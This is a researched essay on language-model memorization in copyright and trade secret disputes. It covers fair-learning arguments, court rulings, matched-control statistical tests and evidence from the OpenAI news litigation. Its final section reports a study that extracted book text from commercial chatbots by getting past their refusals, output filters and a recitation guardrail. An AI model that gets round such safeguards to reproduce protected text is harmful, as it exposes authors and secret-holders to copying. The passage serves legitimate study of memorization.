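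A verbatim match is a close but imperfect test of what copyright protects. Courts also find infringement when two works are substantially similar without being identical, and *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) points out that such similarity is hard to define in an algorithm. It proposes looking at how developers trained the model as well as at its output. Some matching text, however, is free to copy. Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, explain that courts expect near-identity before they find infringement of a mostly factual work, and refuse protection altogether if there are only a few ways to express an idea. "Switch off the power before opening the casing" is probably free to copy because there are few other ways to say it.

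McCabe argues that a model's weights fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works, because they make a system function and do not embody the expression in the training data. That seems right for most of what a model learns, but it is too sweeping for a model from which testers can extract most of a novel.

### Whether a model learns as a reader does

Much of the argument over training compares models with human readers. Lemley and Casey argued for this comparison before chatbots were common, mostly with systems such as self-driving cars in mind. A person may freely use the facts and ideas in a book and can learn them without copying it, but a computer has to copy the whole work to get them. If that copying alone made the use unlawful, authors could stop machines from using material that copyright deliberately leaves to everyone. Lemley and Casey therefore propose that courts presume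 the purpose is fair when someone copies a work to learn its unprotected parts. For example, a developer of self-driving cars might copy a photograph to train the car to recognize the stop sign in it, not to use the photographer's choice of lighting.

They were less sure about a system that studies songs to write songs, because it learns from the expression itself and what it writes may compete with the originals. They thought this kind of learning might still be fair.

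Judge William Alsup went further in 2025, in a suit by authors whose books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. He wrote that charging readers each time they recalled a book from memory would be "unthinkable" (quoted in *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). In his view, someone who memorized the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe copyright. He held the training to be fair use even assuming the models had memorized the books. But the authors had not complained of any infringing output, and the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, records that Anthropic used software to keep such output from users. The order therefore does little to protect a supplier whose model repeats a client's documents.

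*Unfair Learning* (Atkinson, 2025) uses the same comparison against the AI companies. Atkinson argues that if learning excused copying, a student could download every textbook and film without paying, which no court would allow. He thinks people have a better claim to that excuse than models do, because they add more of their own and, above all, because they retain fragments of a book and paraphrase them, while a model can take in thousands of books a day and repeat passages word for word. He also rejects the claim that training takes only ideas. Developers give more weight to well-edited newspapers than to social media posts, and he expects that a model trained on worse prose would be worse even if the facts were the same.

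Alsup had likened the effect on authors to that of teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days after his order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court called this an "inapt analogy" in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. Meta still won, because the authors had offered no evidence of harm from such competition.

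Atkinson's point about the student is weaker than it looks. Lemley and Casey would extend fair learning to people, including scientists who photocopy journal articles for the data. Alsup agreed that authors may charge for access to a book, and he did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies. The objections about recall and scale are much stronger. A tester can at least measure recall for a particular model and text.

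Comparing a model to a human reader does little to protect its supplier from trade secret claims, even if a court fully accepts the comparison. Lemley and Casey defend machine learning on the ground that the value it takes from a work lies in the part that belongs to the public. A secret method is an idea, but it does not belong to the public. People are also not free to use everything they remember. The Seattle insurance salesman had to pay for using client lists he had memorized. A court that treated a model exactly like him could still hold its supplier liable for the settlement rule.

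### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

A model differs from an employee in at least four ways that could matter, one of which is that the supplier can copy it. An engineer who remembers a formula usually works for one new employer at a time, while a supplier can run the same model for every firm in an industry at once.

Scale already matters in trade secret law. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* quotes an appeals court's ruling about Compulife, a company with a database of insurance quotes. The judges thought that looking up quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper, but that using a bot to collect more than any person feasibly could might well be. A general skill, such as writing a clear letter, does not become a secret, though, however many times it is copied. Scale mainly increases the harm when a secret is copied. Once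 a popular model gives out the settlement rule to anyone who asks, the rule may stop being a secret, so the insurer needs to act quickly.

A model also has no livelihood to protect, so the strongest argument for the worker in *Wexler v. Greenberg* does not apply to it. The public still has an interest in competition and in the spread of better methods. A supplier could also hardly serve two insurers if every client owned a share of any general improvement its files produced. These are decent reasons for leaving general skill with the supplier, but they are weaker than the worker's, because a supplier can negotiate with its clients in a way that few employees can with an employer.

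Suppliers settle much of this by contract. McCabe, who negotiated technology contracts for twenty years, finds that vendors' standard terms define the customer's output narrowly and reserve what the system learns for the vendor. He wants courts to look harder at terms that give one company exclusive control over learning that copyright leaves unowned. Other terms favour the client. Dinneen and Vagle quote OpenAI's agreement with businesses, which bars OpenAI from using a client's content "to develop or improve the Services" without the client's consent. They think it is unclear whether this covers uses such as building benchmarks or adjusting system prompts. But a supplier that trained on a client's files under such a term would probably be in breach even if its model had learned only general skill, so an examiner should read the contract before running any test.

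A tester can also ask a model with fixed weights the same question ten thousand times, change a single figure in it, and compare the answers with those of a model that never saw the files. A lawyer cannot do this with an engineer under cross-examination, who may forget, lie or learn from the questions. These tests require access, and Beck Reed Riden points out that a claimant usually cannot get the weights, training data or development history until discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. Many claims fail before that stage.

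Retraining is a more doubtful advantage. Unlike the New York court that could not wipe clean a man's memory in 1911, a judge can order a company to retrain its model. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), there is no reliable or practical way to fully remove information from most language models. Dinneen and Vagle think a court would be unlikely to order a company to delete an entire model over one secret, although it might order royalties. Removal is much easier if the supplier used the client's files only for fine-tuning and kept the earlier version, since it can go back to that version.

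The difference that causes testers the most trouble is that a model learns from many owners at once. Suppose a second insurer had worked out the same settlement rule independently, and the supplier trained on its files too. A model trained without the first insurer's files would still produce the rule, and a tester might conclude that the whole trade knows it when only two firms do. Each firm may have a valid secret, since the law allows independent development. The comparison model must therefore be trained without any client's confidential files, not just without the claimant's.

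### What scholars and courts have said so far

In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy argues that companies must do slightly more to protect their secrets because employees might paste them into a chatbot. She also argues that a model's output can itself be a trade secret, because the law does not require a human creator, and expects AI companies to rely on secrecy and terms of use to protect their own models. Her 2025 post on the blog Written Description, *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy*, considers a supplier that obtains a customer's secret through a chatbot without authorization. She thinks the supplier should not become the secret's rightful owner, but that the customer would struggle to detect this. The post also mentions her research with two co-authors, which suggests that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI.

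No court appears to have decided whether a supplier can rely on the general-skill rule for what its model has learned. xAI's suit against OpenAI might have raised the related question of whether copied files had shaped a model. xAI alleged that engineers had copied its source code before joining OpenAI, but the judge dismissed the claims because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the theft or received the material.

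Most existing rulings concern whether a secret stays legally protected after someone shares it with an AI service. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) discusses two of the first, *Trinidad* and *Heppner*, which denied protection to confidential information shared with a public AI platform. *Heppner* concerned attorney-client privilege, and the court reasoned partly that the platform had no contractual duty of secrecy. A company whose staff shared a secret with a consumer chatbot may therefore have lost protection for it before any question about training arises.

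Legal Era's *Steering Emerging Growth in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* adds that courts have not yet directly addressed whether information is readily ascertainable because a generative model can supply it. An expert could offer evidence on that point by showing that a model trained without the client's files produces the same method, but cannot yet know how much weight a judge will give it.

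## Testing for memorized text with matched controls

A judge can weigh an expert's evidence more easily if the expert can say how often the method goes wrong. Experts can now do this for text with fixed wording, such as the insurer's table of reserves or a page of its claims manual. Cooper and colleagues compare the probability a model gives to a suspect passage with the probabilities it gives to similar passages it cannot have seen. Like any search for copied wording, this method would miss a paraphrase of the early-settlement rule.

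### Why a verbatim match proves little by itself

Most chatbots will repeat a passage when asked. Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from that data word for word. They then did the same with 3,000 passages from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model reproduced 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the new ones. A tester who tried only the training passages could have reported that the model had memorized most of them, when it was only copying them from the prompt.

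The same mistake can occur in methods that look sounder. In a method that Avi Schwarzschild and co-authors proposed in 2024, a program searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes the model produce a target sentence. The tester treats the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version on Meta's Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token string that produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about the shots you don't take. They also found a 22-token string for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. That string already contained some of Brunson's words. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but finding a shorter string that produces it is no evidence that it did.

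Carlini and colleagues used only short prompts when they extracted text from GPT-2, because a model can repeat a sentence on request without having memorized it. Matched controls make this restriction unnecessary. If a prompt gives away the answer, it raises the scores of the controls as much as those of the suspect passages, so the tester finds no difference between them.

### The procedure

Suppose the insurer believes that a supplier's model has memorized the insurer's 2022 claims manual. The tester first chooses the passages to test and fixes their length, which is usually at least 50 tokens in this research. The tester must also decide what counts as the same text. Cooper and colleagues treat a passage as part of the training data if the data contains a near-copy of it, since a model trained on a page with one comma moved has still been trained on essentially the same text.

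The controls have to be absent from the training data, which usually means they were written after the training cutoff. The tester also has to select them by the same rule as the suspect passages, from the same kind of source and at the same length. Pages that the same department wrote from scratch after the cutoff would be good controls for the insurer's manual. Newspaper articles would be poor ones, because a claims manual may be much easier to predict than news, even for a model that has never seen it.

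The tester then fixes the model, its settings, the prompt and the way of scoring, and applies them identically to every passage. The usual prompt is the 50 tokens that come just before the passage in its document. The score is the probability that the model continues the prompt with the whole passage:

$$q(y\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t\mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $y$ is the passage, and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. This is the same multiplication as in the fairy-tale example, where "Once upon a" was the prompt. To score the passage, the tester's software feeds the real text to the model and reads off the probability of each token in turn. Because the model doesn't have to generate the passage, the tester can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling. This requires access to the token probabilities, which a supplier may not give to outsiders.

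Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses a false-positive rate. At 1%, the test will wrongly flag about one in a hundred passages that the model never saw. With $N$ controls, the lowest possible rate is $1/(N+1)$, so a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The tester multiplies the chosen rate by $N+1$, rounds down to a whole number $K$, and uses the $K$th-highest control score as the threshold. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, $K$ is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. A suspect passage counts as memorized only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

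We can make the same decision using a conformal p-value. Statisticians call a test conformal if it works by ranking a new item among known ones.

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. That is below a 1% threshold, so the tester may say that the model memorized the passage. The passage would not meet a 0.1% threshold, because it would have to score higher than all 999 controls.

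If the model had never seen the passage, its score would be one more draw from the same pool as the 999 control scores, equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It would therefore have a 5 in 1,000 chance of ranking fifth or higher. The 1 in the formula's numerator counts the passage itself. This reasoning holds however the scores are distributed, provided that the suspect passage would look like another control if the model had never seen it.

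The false-positive rate is an average over the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a chosen rate of 0.1%, the actual rate will be above 0.1% for about 44% of sets and no higher than 0.18% for 95% of sets. An expert who expects hard questions about the error rate would do better to report the 0.18% bound as well.

The last step is to work out how many tries a user would need to get the passage out of the model.

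### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has not been trained as a chatbot. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding exactly reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens. The floor in the table is the rate at which the same test flags passages that the model cannot have memorized.

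| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced | Floor from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token endings, the model reproduced controls at about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training passages. An examiner testing only training passages would have attributed that entire 7.54% to memorization. For 50-token endings, the control rate was close to zero. The model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text written before the cutoff.

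Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a passage, so they repeated the comparison using generation probabilities and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ten-token endings are often so predictable that a passage needed a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls, while a 50-token ending needed only about 1 in 110,000. The calibrated memorization rate, which is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate, was 1.06% for 10-token endings and 2.64% for 50-token endings. The shorter endings had produced ten times as many exact matches but supported fewer sound claims of memorization. A tester who wants many matches has a reason to use short endings, so opposing counsel should ask how long the endings were.

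The subtraction also helps in comparing models of different sizes. A larger model predicts all text better, including text it has never seen, so a higher rate of exact matches does not show that it memorizes more. With the same passages, 50-token endings and slightly different settings, the calibrated rates for the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70%. The two larger models were effectively tied at this strict false-positive rate, but the largest was clearly ahead at looser ones.

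### Whole books

An author or a company usually wants to know about one document. The conformal test does not apply because there is no population of documents to sample, so Cooper and colleagues score every part of the document, which they call a census.

The experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, and four books from Books3, which was part of the model's training data. The program moved through each book, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the passage, so that many overlapping passages covered every character. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall in at least one passage scoring above a threshold.

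To set the threshold, they paired each book with one that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. In two pairs, both books belong to the same series and share characters. They scored every passage of the later book in the same way, took the highest score and rounded it up to the next power of ten.

The researchers first had to remove quotations from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model has certainly seen. One famous quotation in a control can score so high that almost nothing in the other book exceeds it. The researchers used an AI model to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked every passage before removing it.

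| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | Effectively none | Effectively none |

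A 50-token passage reaches the threshold of $10^{-21}$ if the model gives each token a probability of about 38% on average. In *The Secret of Secrets*, general skill at predicting Dan Brown's prose gets the model to about this threshold but no higher. More than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* scores above it.

The threshold depends on the model as well as the book. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold for *We Were Eight Years in Power* was $10^{-36}$, presumably because a weaker model predicts unfamiliar prose less well. A tester therefore cannot reuse a threshold from a study of another model.

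The census has two limitations that an opposing expert would probably raise. First, it has no false-positive rate, because the threshold is the highest score in one control book, and a different control book would have given a different threshold. However, the last column of the table shows that most of the coverage remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher, so the result does not depend on the exact choice. Second, the researchers left quotations in the four Books3 titles because they wanted to measure the whole of each book. High coverage shows that the model memorized the words, but not that it learned them from the book itself instead of from a review or a fan site that quotes it.

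### Memorized text that no user will ever see

A passage can be far above the threshold and still be out of reach of anyone who uses the model. If the model produces a passage with probability $q$ on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a model has a 0.01 probability of generating a passage on each try, it needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of generating it at least once. For small probabilities, the number of tries needed is about 3 divided by the probability, so a passage with probability $10^{-21}$ would need about $3\times10^{21}$ tries. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

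This is why Cooper and colleagues count a memorized passage as extractable only if a fixed procedure will produce it, with a chosen probability such as 95%, within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, for example, a tester could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% when allowing up to five token changes in each 50-token passage. The model had memorized 68.5% of the book by the matched comparison, so most of what it had memorized would not come out verbatim within that limit.

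An ordinary user would make far fewer than 100,000 tries, but a determined competitor could make that many. Cooper and colleagues also used beam search, which keeps many promising continuations at once instead of drawing one at random. With about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim, including 1.8% of the book that sampling would not have reached in 100,000 tries. An expert who reports a number of tries should therefore also name the extraction method.

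Parties to a lawsuit may need different figures from the same test. The 68.5% is relevant to whether the weights encode the work. The 12.3% is closer to measuring whether users can obtain the work from the product, though even that figure is for a user who already has a page of the book to use as a prompt. If the model would produce the insurer's table of reserves only once in $10^{21}$ tries, competitors have probably not obtained it through the model, but finding the table in the model is still evidence that the supplier trained on the file.

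The calculation also shows that luck cannot plausibly explain why a model can reproduce passages from *The Da Vinci Code*. Any passage that sampling can extract from the book within 100,000 tries has a probability of at least $3\times10^{-5}$, which is more than $10^{16}$ times the highest score in the control book. The control scores indicate how likely a model is to produce a passage by fluent guessing alone. Cooper and colleagues argue that this makes a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually produce Shakespeare by chance, the wrong comparison.

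### How the test goes wrong

Short passages are the hardest to test for memorization. When Cooper and colleagues cut the Wikipedia endings to a single token, the model got 65% of the training passages right and 58% of the controls. They also criticise a published measure called bmc@5, which counts every run of five or more matching words as evidence of extraction. The study that used it prompted models with detailed plot summaries, so a model could assemble some five-word matches from names and phrases in the prompt. Because the study had no controls, nobody can tell how many of its matches arose this way.

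Contaminated controls do less harm, because they can hide memorization but not create it. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, even though the entries were dated 2024, and ten of them were among the highest-scoring controls. When the researchers removed all twelve, the calibrated rate for 50-token endings rose from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate. Contamination is therefore less of a concern when a claimant's expert reports a positive result, but a supplier's expert who chose controls carelessly could hide real memorization.

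Company files are especially likely to reuse earlier text. The insurer's 2025 manual probably repeats whole paragraphs from the 2022 edition, and its letters follow old templates. The tester has to compare the controls with earlier documents and remove what matches, as the researchers did with Poe.

A poor match is more dangerous because it can lead to false claims of memorization. If the controls are harder to predict than the suspect passages, the threshold will be too low, and the test will flag unseen passages more often than its stated rate. A tester who compared the insurer's standard letters with its engineers' accident reports would probably conclude that the model had memorized the letters, even if it had never seen them.

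Sometimes a good control is impossible. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, wrote nothing after the cutoff. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using a looser group, such as other recent mysteries or a wide range of English prose, and saying so when reporting the result. They also applied the highest of the four thresholds, $10^{-21}$, to every book they tested, which made the test stricter for all of them except *The Da Vinci Code*. This is a sensible precaution for any author without a close match.

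Testing more passages tends to produce more false positives. If the insurer's expert tests 1,000 pages of an archive at a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten will look memorized even if the supplier never trained on any of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of passages. But with this correction, the expert would need 19,999 controls to keep the chance of even one false claim below 5% across the 1,000 pages.

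The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of claims that are false. The expert sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and accepts as many as possible, provided that the last one accepted is no higher than a limit that grows with the number accepted. With 1,000 pages and a limit of 5% on false claims, the expert could accept 40 pages if the fortieth p-value were no higher than 40/1,000 × 0.05, or 0.002. Cooper and colleagues did not try this procedure, and they note that it requires scores without ties. Sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens, as they did for most of their results, produces many ties at zero, but sampling from the whole vocabulary avoids them.

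The same problem can arise before the expert is involved. A claimant might search thousands of its documents for the one the model continues best and hand over only that one. That document will look remarkable next to randomly chosen controls, whether or not the supplier trained on it. An expert should ask how many documents the claimant tried, and preferably choose the passages independently.

Finally, a passage that fails the test may still have been in the training data, and the model may have memorized it. All 5,000 earlier Wikipedia passages were in OLMo's training data, yet the test flagged fewer than 3% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Killer Instinct* was in Books3, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. A different prompt or decoding method might have flagged more passages. If a model passes such a test, its supplier can say that this procedure found no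 memorization, but not that the file was never used.

### Is extraction reliable evidence at all?

Some researchers doubt that extracted text shows memorization, and experiments support them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found every training document whose first 25 tokens made the model produce the next 25 exactly, removed those 50-token sequences from the training data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the removed sequences.

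The model probably learned these sequences from near-copies in its training data, rather than reproducing text it had never seen. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a random handful of the sequences and found near-copies of every one. When they removed any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence, the figure fell to about 1%. What remained was mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which describes a repeat of this experiment on a small OLMo 2 model, suggests why near-copies are so common. Much of the text that its model had memorized was software licences and other boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different versions.

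Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy counts as a copy for this purpose, so a model that completes the text has memorized it. Liu's own search makes this reply convincing. The two groups also disagree less than they appear to, because Liu and colleagues were mainly criticizing the practice of deciding what is in a dataset by looking for exact runs of tokens. They found that passing their completion test overlapped heavily with being in the training data.

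Their other experiment matters more to an examiner. They took short texts that were too recent for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, and fine-tuned models on those versions alone. In one case, they replaced about half the tokens at random. Even the smallest model, with half a billion weights, could then reproduce the original text exactly, although no damaged version contained a long run of it. So if a supplier searches its training data for the insurer's manual and finds no exact match, the model may still have learned the manual, and the search has to cover near-copies and fragments as well.

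Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, raise a different objection. Producing a text does not prove that a model memorized it, because a model can correctly answer an addition problem it has never seen, and a clever enough prompt can make it output almost any string. They trained models on increasingly large collections of deduplicated web passages. When the collection was small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the collection grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate on 10,000 passages the models had never seen. They concluded that, at that point, generalization explained all the successful completions.

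Cooper and colleagues make the same reply about near-copies here, but it is weaker because Morris and colleagues had taken care over duplicates. Their method provides a better reply. A matched test compares training passages with unseen ones, and when the two rates are equal, the test gives no evidence of memorization. Morris's result therefore shows that a raw extraction rate can mislead, but it does not undermine an extraction claim that has been checked against controls. The two rates can also differ for a real model. On Wikipedia, OLMo reproduced 0.74% of the 50-token endings it had trained on, against a floor of 0.04%, perhaps because other websites often copy Wikipedia.

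The finding is uncomfortable for a company whose files a supplier used, because a confidential manual probably appears only once or twice in a huge training collection, and Morris and colleagues found no excess extraction in that situation. If the supplier instead fine-tuned a model on the files of a few clients, the case would be closer to the small collections, which their models could reproduce in full. They trained their models from scratch, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an examiner should find out early whether the files were used in the original training or in fine-tuning.

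In *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter comparison than matched controls provide. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words, so has less to memorize. When they re-examined strings that earlier studies had reported as memorized, they found that most were predictable from context and few contained private information.

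They would therefore give every string its own threshold, the best that a model can do on that string without having trained on it. This is fairer than one threshold for a whole group of passages, under which a numbered list in the insurer's manual might beat controls made of ordinary prose simply because lists are easy to predict. A tester can reduce this problem by matching lists with lists and tables with tables. Setting a threshold for each string requires training another model without the passage, which usually only the supplier can do.

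## Ordinary use, deliberate extraction and the evidence courts have seen

A matched control can show that a model has memorized a passage, but not whether anyone will ever receive it. To find out, an examiner can search records of what users received, or deliberately try to extract the passage and report how much the model produces. Experts in the copyright cases against OpenAI have done both for the same publishers' articles, and their results differ by a factor of thousands.

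Which measurement matters depends on the claim. The rate in ordinary use is relevant if a publisher says that the product's answers infringe, or that people read them instead of the original. The results of deliberate extraction are better evidence of what the weights contain and how well the supplier's safeguards work. The insurer with a confidential table of reserves should care mainly about deliberate extraction, because a competitor who wants the table won't behave like an ordinary user and only has to succeed once.

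### Twenty million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in New York is hearing its case together with cases brought by the Daily News papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, the Intercept and Ziff Davis. In September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million logged ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim outputs, a rate of 0.00012%. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates of 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News papers, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for the Intercept. The longest passages anyone identified were 29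 and 43 words. Only the 43-word passage exceeds the 50 tokens, about 37 words, that researchers usually require to call a match memorized.

OpenAI concludes that regurgitation is extremely rare, that people don't use ChatGPT to read old news articles, and that its models refuse when someone tries. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports that in the authors' cases, which the same judge is hearing, OpenAI says no more than 0.00007% of chats contain regurgitated book text, usually a few dozen words at a time. The authors have also asked for partial summary judgment.

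The publishers think the sample is worthless. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed in July, they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They accuse the company of deleting billions of chats after the Times sued. They say it replaced more than a million of the sampled chats because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version OpenAI handed over had about 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week before fact discovery closed, but the publishers say their names and web domains were still missing in many places.

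Redaction could lower the figure of 24 directly, since a search for an exact run of words fails if a tool has blanked out a name in the middle. Deletion would affect it only if the deleted chats differed from the ones that survived. They may have, because someone who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall has more reason than most to delete the chat, but this is now very hard to check. The publishers also say that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. That affects their claims about web search more than their claims about memorization, because the fetched text was in the prompt.

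Even a perfect sample would leave the percentage hard to interpret, because most of the 20 million chats presumably had nothing to do with news. If only 10,000 of the users had asked for the text of an article (an invented figure), 24 successes would be a rate of 0.24%, 2,000 times higher. Chance is a smaller problem, since a count of 24 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 15 to 36. At least one of the publishers' experts must have used a different denominator, because 0.000002% of 20 million is less than half a chat. A tiny rate can also still produce many copies. The publishers put the number of ChatGPT logs in the tens of billions, and at OpenAI's rate every ten billion chats would contain 12,000 verbatim outputs.

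So an examiner who reports a rate of this kind should say what it is a rate of, and give the count as well.

### Prompting on purpose

The experts on both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. The figures below all come from OpenAI, which had an incentive to present the publishers' results as small.

| Who | What they did | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, giving over 68,000 outputs | No verbatim text |
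| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles, one from each news outlet | On average 2.3% of each article |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts, some to models and settings that the public ChatGPT doesn't offer | Part of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

Finding no regurgitation in 68,000 outputs is not conclusive, because a model that regurgitated once in every 23,000 outputs would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result. That rate is more than 30 times the one in the chat logs. The experiment does show that asking about an article in an ordinary way rarely leads the model to reproduce its text.

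OpenAI describes the 250 million prompts as an extraordinary effort. The case concerns about 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, so the prompts come to about 23 per article if the publishers' experts spread them evenly. The publishers' figures imply that under 0.12% of all the text came out. OpenAI's own expert made nearly 500 attempts on each of 19 articles, and the average share recovered was about 20 times higher. The two teams may have counted matches differently, and 19 articles is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the amount of text recovered depends heavily on how hard someone tries on each article.

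The percentages also conceal how many articles are involved. OpenAI gives only an upper limit, but 2.6% of 10.8 million is about 280,000 articles.

PPC Land reports that OpenAI compares its figures with the 16% of the text that the authors' side extracted in the Google Books case. Google won that case. The comparison helps OpenAI's argument that nobody would use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper. It doesn't show whether the weights contain the articles, because Google never denied having copies of the books. The figures of 24 chats in 20 million and 2.6% of the articles can both be correct because they are shares of different things, chats and articles. Neither gives an upper limit on what the model has memorized.

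### Whole books from commercial models

The newspaper articles were a less promising target than famous novels, which appear in whole or in part on many websites. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright. They mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorized by a Llama model. They gave each system the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue, supplying no more of the book's text after that. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with this first request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got past their refusals. The researchers also adjusted each system's settings to avoid output filters, and had to work around a guardrail that stopped Gemini from reciting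 copyrighted text.

To score the result, they lined up the output with the book and counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order. The share recovered is the number of words in those blocks divided by the number of words in the book. The measure is strict because it ignores shorter matches and may miss passages that come out in the wrong order. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

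| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each system, picked the settings that worked best, and mostly reported the best run, so these results should not be read as a ranking. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, though even its 4.0% amounted to about 3,200 words. A more intensive version of the test extracted other parts of books from the same model, so its refusals show that a safeguard was working, not that the rest of the book was absent from the weights.

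A Harry Potter novel is also an unusual case. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. One of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*, failed the opening test with all four systems, although it was in the same pirated collection as the others. An examiner who tested only *Harry Potter* would greatly overestimate how much of an ordinary author's work these systems can repeat, while a supplier that tested only *The Duchess War* would underestimate it.

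The researchers also tested the systems on a novel published in July 2025, after all four training cutoffs, and none could continue it. This single control gives no false-positive rate, but a false positive would have to be a near-copy of 100 words or more, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. The strict criterion also separated copying from paraphrase. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote pages with the right characters and events in different words, and scored zero. A model could paraphrase a method from an insurer's manual in the same way, and this score would miss it too.

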